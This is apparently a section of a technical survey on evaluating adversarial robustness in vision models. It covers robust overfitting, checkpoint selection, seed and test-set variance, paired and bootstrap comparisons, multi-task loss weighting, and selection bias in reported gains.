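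These are single scores on one dataset, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold on others. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) supports this warning. It tried 18 values of weight decay, apparently on networks without adversarial training. Against perturbations made on another model, accuracy was highest (41%) at 4×10⁻⁶ and zero at 5×10⁻⁴. Against an attacker who queries the model, accuracy was highest (34%) at 8×10⁻⁵, where accuracy against the transferred perturbations was 1%. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the weight decays next to the one that gave 41% gave 27% and 18%. But the best weight decay clearly depends on the attack, at least for this kind of network.

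### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. In ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it can be much less robust than an earlier one. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell to 48.6% by the end while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

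| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Early stopping means keeping an earlier checkpoint, usually the one with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues compared it with other remedies on a PreActResNet-18. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with tuned weight decay, 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of training images) and 51.2% with cutout (which masks a patch of each image). Early stopping alone gave 53.1%. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

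*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found overfitting in CIFAR-10 models trained at perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, but it was much milder at 2/255 than at the larger budgets. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters more for models trained against large perturbations. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports the same overfitting in training that guards against shifts in the whole data distribution. Current recipes account for both weight decay and checkpoint choice. For example, *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) trains its robust ResNet-18 models with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and selects checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images.

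The held-out images matter because choosing the best checkpoint on the test set makes the score too high. Robust accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the highest score tends to be high partly by chance. This bias was small for the PreActResNet-18, which scored 53.1% when the checkpoint was chosen with 1,000 images set aside from the training set and 53.3% when it was chosen on the test set. The bias could be much larger for the models trained with unlabelled images, whose accuracy swung by several points between epochs even after training had converged. Choosing on the test set therefore favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more during training.

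### How an untuned baseline produces a gain

If researchers tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, the measured gain includes the benefit of tuning. Pang and colleagues' results for PGD training and TRADES show how large that benefit can be. Both methods use a WRN-34-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and AutoAttack measures their robustness. Each table cell shows the gain of TRADES over PGD training.

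| | TRADES, weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ (50.9%) | TRADES, weight decay 5×10⁻⁴ (53.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2×10⁻⁴ (48.7%) | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| PGD training, 5×10⁻⁴ (52.2%) | −1.3 | +1.6 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES gains about 2 points. Tuning only TRADES more than doubles the gain, and tuning only the baseline reverses it.

Different checkpoint rules can have an even larger effect. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES themselves, its robust accuracy was 55.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the end. Compared with their PGD results of 56.8% and 48.6%, TRADES is 0.9 points behind if both methods stop early and 0.8 points ahead if neither does. A paper that took the best checkpoint of TRADES and the last one of PGD training would report a gain of 7.3 points. (The two evaluations may have used slightly different attacks, which would change these numbers a little.)

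Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements on PGD training, including TRADES. That conclusion now seems too strong. Their PGD models used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, whereas the TRADES code used 2×10⁻⁴, so their comparison resembles the −1.3 cell in the table. Rice and colleagues also measured robustness with PGD. Pang and colleagues found a smaller gain for TRADES under PGD (0.8 points at equal weight decay) than under AutoAttack.

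Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained both TRADES and PGD training with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and validation-based early stopping. TRADES scored 51.9% and PGD training 50.8%. MART, another method in the same experiment, also beat PGD training by 1.1 points, but with extra unlabelled data it scored 0.2 points lower than PGD training. All three studies are consistent with TRADES having a real advantage of 1 or 2 points, far less than the 7.3 points that mismatched checkpoints would produce.

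A fair baseline therefore needs the same tuning effort, training data and checkpoint rule as the proposed method. Copying the proposed method's settings to the baseline is better than using old ones, but it may still favour the proposed method because the researchers chose the settings for it.

### Variation from the training seed

When training settings are equal, some of the remaining difference between results is due to chance. The training seed, the attack's random choices and the selection of test images each contribute, and repeating an experiment while varying only one of them reveals little about the effect of the others.

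When adversarial training is stable, the random seed has a modest effect. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet ten times and report a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%, or 58.41 ± 0.25% with extra data. Clean accuracy varied more, by ±1.20 points without extra data. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 five times with and without its defence. Under 100 steps of PGD, the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.18 points and the average gain was 2.3 points, which is too large for the seed to plausibly explain.

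Other methods vary much more. Without a safeguard, the robustness of the fast method from the first section collapses in about half of its runs. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives another example from a different threat model, in which an attacker retrains a published model to make it harmful. The table shows harmfulness after 20 epochs of this retraining, where lower is better.

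| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

The main comparison used only the first seed, in which RepNoise is 12 points better. It is worse in the other two.

The largest spread is in certified robustness, the share of images for which a verifier can prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST. The standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness at a budget of 0.007. They compare this spread with the improvements of 2 to 10 points that 11 papers claimed without confidence intervals.

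The comparison seems too harsh. Le and Cao describe ordinary training, whereas methods for certified robustness typically train networks to be easy to certify, which may well reduce the spread. Their budget also lies where the curve is very steep. Average certified robustness falls from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. Shifting the networks' curves sideways by about 0.001, a seventh of the budget, would therefore produce a spread of 28.9 points. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a small spread in clean accuracy means a small spread in robustness. It is also a reason to measure the spread across seeds at several budgets, since the spread can depend on how steep the curve is at each one.

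### Variation from the attack and the test images

An attack's random starting points usually affect robustness results the least. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four models and found very small fluctuations. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) ran a learned attack four times on each of four robust CIFAR-10 models, and the standard deviation was about 0.01 points. Black-box attacks can be less stable. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the black-box component of AutoAttack, reports ten runs on 1,000 images for a robust MNIST model. The standard deviation was 0.1 points under ℓ∞ but 1.4 under ℓ2. Repeating an attack measures only the variation from the attack's own randomness, so a small spread across attack seeds is not evidence that a second training run would give the same score.

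The test images often matter more than either seed. If a model has a true robust accuracy p under a given attack and the N test images are independent, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.5, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000, as in the first section. Training ten networks and averaging their scores on the same 1,000 images reduces the variation caused by the random seed but leaves most of this error, because all ten are tested on that sample, which may be easier or harder than average.

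In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the sources of variation on five tasks, repeating the training 200 times for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training images and the search for good settings each caused about as much as the initial weights. The formula above matched the observed sampling error well on the three classification tasks they checked. They measured ordinary performance, so the proportions may differ for robust accuracy. However, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks on MNIST, where the size of adversarial perturbations varied less between five training seeds for one image than between images for one seed.

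Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers who ran each method once and accepted a difference as large as a typical published improvement would wrongly declare a winner in about 10% of cases and miss about 75% of real improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend running the two methods in pairs, with new seeds and data splits each time, and checking whether the new method wins at least 75% of the pairs and whether the confidence interval for its win rate excludes 50%. In the simulations, this reduced false wins to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, winning 75% of the time corresponds to an average gain of about 0.95σ.

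### Paired comparison

Researchers who compare two models normally attack both on the same images, which allows a much more precise test than the formula for a single score suggests. Suppose each model has about 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 images. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference between them a standard error of √2 × 1.6, or about 2.2 points. But only images on which one model withstands the attack and the other fails contribute to that difference.

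Let b be the number of images that survive only under model A, and c the number that survive only under model B. The gain of A over B and its standard error are

gain = (b − c)/N
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

With b = 60 and c = 40, the gain is 20/1,000, or 2 points, and the standard error is √99.6/1,000, or about 1 point. The gain is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence. Without pairing, the same gain would be less than one standard error.

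Pairing helps most when the models agree on most images. If 260 images survived only under A and 240 only under B, the gain would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be 2.2 points, no better than for independent samples. A reader who has only the two accuracy figures can't tell which case applies, so papers need to report either the two counts or the result for every image.

A paired test on two trained networks compares only those networks, and another training run could reverse the result. A comparison of the methods must also include the variation between seeds. For example, if two models disagree on 10% of 10,000 images, the paired standard error is about 0.32 points. If each method also has a seed standard deviation of 0.23 points, the combined standard error is roughly √(0.32² + 0.23² + 0.23²), or 0.45 points. With five runs of each method, it falls to about 0.35. On these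 assumptions, a half-point gain from single runs is weak evidence that one method is better, and a 2-point gain is strong evidence.

### Video frames and resampling by sequence

All these formulas assume independent test items, but video frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A tracker, which follows an object through a video, uses its earlier predictions to decide where to look next, so once it loses the object it may fail on every later frame. Bouthillier and colleagues note that correlated errors make scores vary more than the independent formula predicts.

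The size of the effect follows from the variance of an average. If each of m frames has variance V and any two have a correlation of r, the average over the sequence has variance

V/m + ((m − 1)/m)·r·V.

More frames shrink the first term but not the second, so the variance never falls below r·V. With 300 frames and r = 0.5, the variance is about V/2, so the whole sequence gives about as much precision as two independent frames. A test set of 100 such sequences has 30,000 frames. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, but treating the frames as independent would give 0.3. Real correlations fade as frames get further apart, but the number of sequences usually limits precision far more than the number of frames does.

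The remedy is to treat the sequence as the unit. A bootstrap then estimates the error by drawing new samples of whole sequences from the data.

1. For each sequence, average the score over its frames for both models and take the difference.
2. Draw as many sequences as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the sequences drawn.
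4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Using the difference keeps the comparison paired, and drawing whole sequences preserves the correlation between frames. For a small illustration, suppose the gains on five sequences are +12, +1, 0, −1 and −2 points. The average gain is 2 points, but its standard error across sequences is about 2.5. About a third of the bootstrap samples omit the first sequence, and in most of those the gain is negative. With 300 frames per sequence, a calculation over all 1,500 frames could easily have made the same gain look secure. (Five sequences are too few for a trustworthy interval, with or without a bootstrap.)

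Sequences can also be correlated. If several clips come from the same recording or show the same person, it is safer to resample whole recordings or people than individual clips.

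## Multi-task loss weights

When a network learns several tasks, the weight λ of each auxiliary loss can change the main task's robustness. There are two main reasons to expect an added task to help. First, the tasks share features. A network trained only to label road and pavement can rely on surface texture, which a small perturbation can alter. If the same backbone also has to estimate distance, it must represent the shape of the scene, and the labelling head may come to depend on that as well. Second, when an attacker tries to damage both outputs, the gradients of the two losses can cancel. Where they point in opposite directions, a change that harms one output helps the other.

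### The square-root theorem

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned the cancellation argument into a theorem. They define a model's vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. For a very small budget ε, the loss is nearly linear around the image, so under an ℓ2 budget the largest change is about ε times the length of the loss gradient.

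Suppose the attacker targets M tasks and the joint loss is the average of their losses. Let r_i be the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the image. The theorem assumes that these gradients average to zero over the data and have the same distribution, so each has the same average squared length σ². The joint gradient is R = (r_1 + … + r_M)/M, and its average squared length is

E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [sum of E‖r_i‖² over all tasks + 2 · sum of E(r_i · r_j) over all pairs].

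If the gradients are uncorrelated, the pair terms are zero and the M remaining terms give

E‖R‖² = Mσ²/M² = σ²/M.

The joint gradient therefore has a typical length of σ/√M. Four tasks halve the vulnerability, and 100 tasks reduce it to a tenth.

Correlation between the gradients weakens the effect. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the typical length becomes σ·√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). With ρ = 0.5, four tasks reduce the vulnerability only to 0.79 of its original value, and adding more tasks cannot reduce it below 0.71.

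Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that the model has converged, but convergence makes the average gradient with respect to the network's weights vanish, not necessarily the average gradient with respect to the image. They also use the ℓ2 norm and assume this loses no generality, although all their experiments used ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget, vulnerability depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If two tasks depend on different halves of the image and have equally large gradients, averaging the gradients reduces the ℓ2 norm to 0.71 times that of either one but leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged, because no two values cancel.

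### Attacking the joint loss or one task

The theorem applies to an attacker who maximises the joint loss. An attacker who wants to damage only the main task can follow r_1 alone, and under the theorem's assumptions r_1 has length σ however many other heads the network has.

The same assumptions show how much this matters. A joint attack moves the image a distance ε in the direction of R. With uncorrelated gradients, this raises the main task's loss by about

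ε · (r_1 · R)/‖R‖ = ε · (σ²/M)/(σ/√M) = εσ/√M,

whereas a direct attack raises it by εσ. With four tasks, the joint attack does half as much damage to the main task, but the attacker can avoid this loss by ignoring the other three. An extra head can protect the main task from a direct attack only if training with it changes the backbone, and the theorem makes no prediction about that.

Mao and colleagues tested both attacks. On Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes, they attacked all of a model's tasks together. The segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) was 15.8% for a model trained on segmentation alone, 16.0% with depth estimation added, and 16.4% with image reconstruction also added. Depth estimation improved more, as its error fell from 6.81 to 6.08 and then 5.81.

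The next table compares the single-task model with one of the multi-task models under direct attacks on segmentation at a budget of 4/255. The Houdini attack targets the segmentation score itself.

| Attack | Segmentation only | With auxiliary training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.4% | 26.8% | +0.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.0% | 14.8% | +1.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 11.4% | 12.8% | +1.4 |
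| PGD, 50 steps | 10.5% | 11.7% | +1.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.2% | 11.2% | +1.1 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.0% | 6.2% | +1.2 |

The gain shrinks as PGD takes more steps but seems to level off near 1 point. Each model has only one score, so seed variation could account for part of a difference this small.

Their larger experiment used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 11 main tasks, alone and with each of the ten others as an auxiliary task, and attacked the main task directly with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. The auxiliary task improved robustness in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10.2%. The effect varied widely between pairs. Adding depth raised the segmentation score under attack from 13.4% to 19.3%, while adding 2D edge detection raised it only to 14.0%. Adding reshading (predicting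 how the scene would look under a new light) made one of the depth tasks 17% worse.

For each pair, they tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 and kept the more robust model. By chance alone, the better of two models would beat a single baseline run about two times in three, or about 73 times in 110. The actual result, 90 of 110, is still higher, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if chance predicted only half.

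Multi-task training also helped when combined with adversarial training, raising the segmentation score under the Houdini attack from 17.1% to 19.5%. As written, though, the algorithm updates the single-task model once per batch, on images that attack the main task, and gives the multi-task model a second update on images that attack all the tasks together. The 2.4-point gain may therefore come partly from the additional training.

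### Unequal weights and the scale of the losses

The theorem uses equal weights, but the same calculation works for unequal ones. Let the main task have weight 1 and the auxiliary task weight λ, and divide both by 1 + λ so that they sum to 1. If the gradients are uncorrelated and equally long, the joint gradient's length relative to the single-task one is

√(1 + λ²)/(1 + λ).

For several weights, the table gives this value, the length without the division, and how much an attack on the joint loss damages the main task relative to a direct attack.

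| λ | Joint gradient, weights summing to 1 | Joint gradient, weights 1 and λ | Damage to the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0.2, the joint gradient is 15% shorter, but the joint attack still does 98% as much damage to the main task. Nearly all of the reduction comes from dividing by 1.2, which averages the main loss with one that the attack raises only slightly. Without the division, the joint gradient gets longer as λ grows. Gradient length is therefore a poor measure of robustness for choosing λ, because whether it rises or falls can depend on how researchers normalise the weights.

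Real networks may not follow any of these columns. Changing λ changes what the backbone learns, so the main task's gradient differs between λ = 0 and λ = 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is often too large for the linear approximation to hold, and a gradient with a larger norm does not always mean a lower segmentation score.

The two gradients are also rarely the same length. If the auxiliary gradient is k times as long as the main one, its effective weight is kλ. With k = 10 and λ = 0.2, the joint gradient is √(1 + 2²)/1.2, or 1.86 times the single-task length, even though dividing by 1.2 makes the weights sum to 1. Mao and colleagues observed a similar effect with depth estimation. The joint gradient got shorter as they added other tasks, but not when they added depth, which they attributed to the wide range of depth values.

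A value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of each loss. If the depth loss is the average absolute error, measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 100, so λ = 0.01 in centimetres affects the backbone as much as λ = 1 in metres. In the Cityscapes experiments, depth had a weight of 0.001 as an auxiliary task for segmentation, while segmentation had a weight of 0.1 as an auxiliary task for depth. It does not follow that depth had a hundredth of segmentation's influence.

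### A wider test of the claim

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested whether the benefit held in other settings. They trained 935 models on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks, usually with a ResNet-18 backbone and equal weights. Their standard attack was 25-step ℓ∞ PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, twice the budget in most of the earlier experiments.

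They found that the benefit depended on three settings:

- **Norm.** Auxiliary tasks helped under ℓ2 attacks but not reliably under ℓ∞ attacks.
- **Budget.** Of the four ℓ∞ budgets they tried (4, 8, 16 and 32/255), the benefit was unreliable at every one above 4/255.
- **Architecture.** They also tried Xception, WideResNet and two larger ResNets, and found no reliable benefit on any of them. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to a direct attack than the single-task ones.

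The comparison of norms is of limited use because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks have the same budget of 8/255. In a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 norm more than 400 times as large. The ℓ2 attack was therefore far weaker, which may be why the benefit persisted.

Relative vulnerability, the increase in error under attack divided by the error on clean images, makes tasks with different units comparable. But dividing by clean error makes models that perform poorly on clean images look more robust. If one model's error rises from 1 to 6 under attack and another's rises from 2 to 8, the second model has the larger error both with and without the attack, yet its relative vulnerability is 3, compared with 5 for the first.

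Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task to the attack raises the joint vulnerability by at most ε times the sum of the gradient lengths of the new task and the most vulnerable existing task. This upper bound doesn't show that vulnerability rises, but in their measurements on a model trained on five tasks, it often rose as the attack covered more of them, mostly when the attack began to include segmentation.

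They then replaced the equal weights with weights that the creators of Taskonomy had optimised. The table shows relative vulnerability to direct attacks (lower is better) for four of the 20 pairs they tested.

| Main task (auxiliary task) | PGD: alone | PGD: equal weights | PGD: optimised weights | APGD: alone | APGD: equal weights | APGD: optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (depth) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
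| Depth (segmentation) | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Surface normals (segmentation) | 10.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Edges (segmentation) | 22.6 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 81.8 | 135.4 | 125.8 |

The optimised weights reduced vulnerability in all 20 pairs under PGD, but under APGD they reduced it in 11, increased it in eight and left one unchanged. The general advantage also disappeared under an attack Ghamizi and colleagues designed, which reweights the tasks at each step according to how much each loss has risen. Sweeping λ with only the 25-step PGD attack would therefore show a large gain that a stronger attack mostly eliminates.

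Their explanation is that PGD concentrates on whichever task dominates the joint loss, and the optimised weights make that task less dominant. This could explain the results for joint attacks, but not for direct attacks, which use only one loss. For those, it seems more likely that the fixed-step attack was too weak or that its gradients were misleading.

The results for equal weights are less negative than Ghamizi and colleagues suggest. They write that no single-task model was more vulnerable than the corresponding multi-task models under ℓ∞. But in their PGD table, the auxiliary task reduces vulnerability to a direct attack in 11 of the 20 pairs, including all four for surface normals and all four for edges. Under APGD, the benefit remains for surface normals but reverses in every pair for edges. The data support their conclusion that adding or weighting tasks blindly gives false assurance,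 but some pairs do seem to help.

They suggest finding good task pairs with less compute. The correlation was 0.94 between vulnerability with a ResNet-18 and vulnerability with a ResNet-50, and 0.98 between clean performance and robustness. These correlations seem to pool pairs with different main tasks, whose vulnerabilities range from below 1 to above 20. They may therefore mostly reflect the main task, which the user has already chosen, and be little help in choosing an auxiliary task.

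### Chosen tasks and automatic weights

Two years later, members of the same group reported a more favourable result. Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, combined adversarial training with auxiliary tasks and let an algorithm choose the weights. For each batch, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT) works as follows:

1. Transform the images if the auxiliary task requires it, for example by rotating them.
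2. Run PGD against the main task only.
3. Compute each task's loss on the clean and the perturbed images, and add a penalty that depends on the angle between the tasks' gradients and on their relative size.
4. Choose weights for these losses that give an update direction in which all of them fall, and update the network.

The weighting method, MGDA, is designed to reach a point where no loss can be reduced without increasing another. After training, the user removes the auxiliary heads.

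The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-50 with three auxiliary tasks: telling vehicles from animals (Macro), restoring the order of scrambled image pieces (Jigsaw) and predicting how far an image had been rotated (Rotation). All attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

| Auxiliary task | Clean | Main robustness test | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 39.1% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
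| Macro | 73.7% | 48.4% | 40.9% | 32.5% |
| Jigsaw | 44.0% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 29.6% |
| Rotation | 56.5% | 36.1% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

Macro helps in every test, by 9.3 points in the main test but only 0.9 under APGD and 5.5 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD, yet with Jigsaw it is 6.6 points higher. The two sets of scores probably come from different test images or attack settings.

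The baseline is also weak. Even the Macro model reaches only 32.5% under AutoAttack, whereas the smaller PreActResNet-18 in the first section reached about 47% with ordinary PGD training. Part of the gain may therefore disappear with a better-tuned baseline.

Whether Macro helps depends on the weights. With equal weights it scores 32.2% in the main test, 6.9 points below the single-task model, and with MGDA it scores 9.3 points above that model. Two other weighting methods give 35.6% and 44.7%. But GAT also weights the losses on clean and perturbed images, so equal weights give the clean images more influence than they have in ordinary PGD training. This probably explains why the equal-weight model has the highest clean accuracy of the four, 83.0%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the balance between tasks from the effect of the balance between clean and perturbed images.

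Robust accuracy also depends on the loss used in the training attack. When PGD attacked both tasks during training instead of only the main one, the Macro model's robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 36.5%, below the single-task baseline.

No auxiliary task was best on every dataset. In chest X-rays, Ghamizi and colleagues measured robustness as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50% corresponds to guessing. Adding the Jigsaw task raised the AUC for detecting fluid in the lungs from 55.7% to 70.5%, although it reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the main test. For detecting a collapsed area of lung, adding the patient's gender as a task raised the AUC from 58.8% to 83.3%, while adding age lowered it.

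### Attacks built for multi-task models

Evaluating a model's tasks jointly raises the same problem of scale for the attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that an attack on the sum of the losses behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone, because segmentation's gradient dominated the sum. Their remedy is to divide each task's gradient by its current loss, so that each step follows the sign of

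∇L_1/L_1 + ∇L_2/L_2 + … + ∇L_M/L_M.

Multiplying one of the losses by 100 no longer changes the attack, since it multiplies both the gradient and the loss.

The balanced attack was tested on models that predict segmentation, surface normals and depth in indoor scenes. With a fully shared backbone and a budget of 8/255, PGD on the summed loss worsened performance by an average of 58.8% over the three tasks, and the balanced attack worsened it by 88.5%. Attacking depth alone caused an even larger average drop, 105.7%. This is possible because depth error can grow without limit, while a segmentation score can fall by at most 100%. Joint evaluations therefore need to report each task separately.

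Zhang and colleagues also varied how many backbone layers the tasks shared. They measured transfer as the damage to the other tasks divided by the damage to the task under attack. As sharing increased from no layers to all of them, transfer rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface normals and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth. Sharing features might make the main task more robust, but it also lets an attacker damage several outputs at once.

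Even separate networks offer limited protection against a joint attack. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked an object detector and a segmentation model with different backbones. A single perturbation reduced the detector's average precision from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. In the theorem's limiting case, enough uncorrelated tasks make it impossible to fool them all, but these two tasks seem far from that limit.

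### How later papers describe the evidence

Later papers often cite the positive result without its conditions. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that robustness increases with the number of tasks, although their own experiments show a drawback of sharing. The version Ghamizi and colleagues published at AAAI in 2022 may have added to the confusion. Its list of contributions presents careful weighting as a remedy and excludes adaptive attacks only in the next sentence.

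The August 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues contains both accounts. In its review of related work, it says that multi-task learning increases robustness and calls the positive effects "quite well-explored". In its sections on choosing models and on open problems, it repeats the reservations that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks and that adding a vulnerable task can make the whole model less robust. The paper's own method does not depend on the disputed claim, since it detects attacks by checking whether two models' outputs agree.

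### What a sweep of λ must hold fixed

A sweep trains the same network at several values of λ to see how the main task's robustness changes. To attribute the changes to the auxiliary task, researchers need to control for several other factors.

- **The losses.** The units and the way of combining pixels must stay the same. Summing a loss over 256 × 256 pixels instead of averaging it multiplies it by 65,536. Reporting the relative size of the two gradients at the backbone helps others to translate λ to their own losses.
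- **The main task's weight.** If the weights sum to 1, raising λ from 0 to 1 halves the main task's weight. With plain gradient descent, this halves the main task's effective learning rate and doubles weight decay relative to its loss. The form L_main + λ·L_aux avoids this, but the total update may grow with λ, so the best learning rate may still change.
- **The training images and computation.** Every model needs the same number of updates and perturbed images, and the same training attack. If the auxiliary task requires rotated or scrambled images, the λ = 0 model should train on them too. Otherwise the sweep also measures the effect of the transformation.
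- **The test attack.** It should maximise the main task's loss alone, with the same budget at every λ and enough effort to converge. An attack on the weighted training loss gets diverted as λ grows. In the idealised table above, its damage to the main task falls to 71% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 5, so robustness would appear to rise even if the main task were no harder to attack.
- **The score.** The main task's absolute performance under attack belongs next to its clean performance, because a relative measure can improve when clean performance gets worse.

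Since the relative size of the gradients is usually unknown in advance, the values of λ should be spaced by factors, for example 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Two non-zero values, as in the Taskonomy pairs, are too few to show whether robustness peaks, levels off or just fluctuates. Researchers should also train with several seeds at each value and choose the best λ on held-out data, a problem the next section discusses.

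Methods such as MGDA have no single λ to sweep, because the weights change with every batch. Researchers can instead record the average weights and train a second model with those weights fixed. If the second model is equally robust, the benefit came from the average balance between the losses, and a sweep over fixed weights could have found that balance.

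## Designing and reporting a sensitivity analysis

Suppose a paper reports 50% robust accuracy for its method at 8/255 and 48% for the baseline. This gain of 2 points could have several explanations:

- Noise: the new method had a lucky training run, or the test images happened to suit it.
- Selection: the researchers tried several variants and reported the best.
- An attack gap: the attack works less well on the new model than on the baseline.
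- A local effect: the gain is real, but only at this setting or similar ones.

The measured gain is the true gain at this setting, plus the difference between the two attack gaps, plus noise e. The noise averages zero if the researchers fixed the comparison in advance, but it is positive on average if they picked the variant because it scored highest. Researchers can't work out all these terms from one measured gain, and even if they knew the true gain at one setting, they couldn't infer the gain at another from it.

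Retraining both methods with new seeds and testing them on new images shows whether a gain comes from noise or from selecting favorable results. A stronger attack, adapted to the new model, shows whether the gain appeared because the original attack was too weak against that model. Only measurements at other settings can show whether the gain is limited to settings close to the original ones. It makes sense to check the attack first, because measuring the gain at 50 settings is of little use if the attack is weak at all of them.

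### The gain that selection produces

Suppose researchers train a baseline once and five variants once each, and none of the variants has a real effect. All six scores then come from the same distribution, so the baseline is equally likely to take any rank from first to sixth. At least one variant beats it with probability 5/6, and all five beat it with probability 1/6.

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ between runs, the best of the five variants exceeds the baseline by 1.16σ on average. The table gives the same quantities for other numbers of variants.

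| Variants tried | Some variant beats the baseline | All variants beat it | Average lead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 1.87σ |

Gowal and colleagues found a seed variation of σ = 0.23 points for stable adversarial training. At that level, selecting among five variants adds only about 0.3 points, but it adds 2.3 points if σ is 2.

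When five variants share one baseline run, an unlucky baseline makes all of them look good. Five wins over that baseline are therefore weaker evidence than five wins in independent comparisons, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times.

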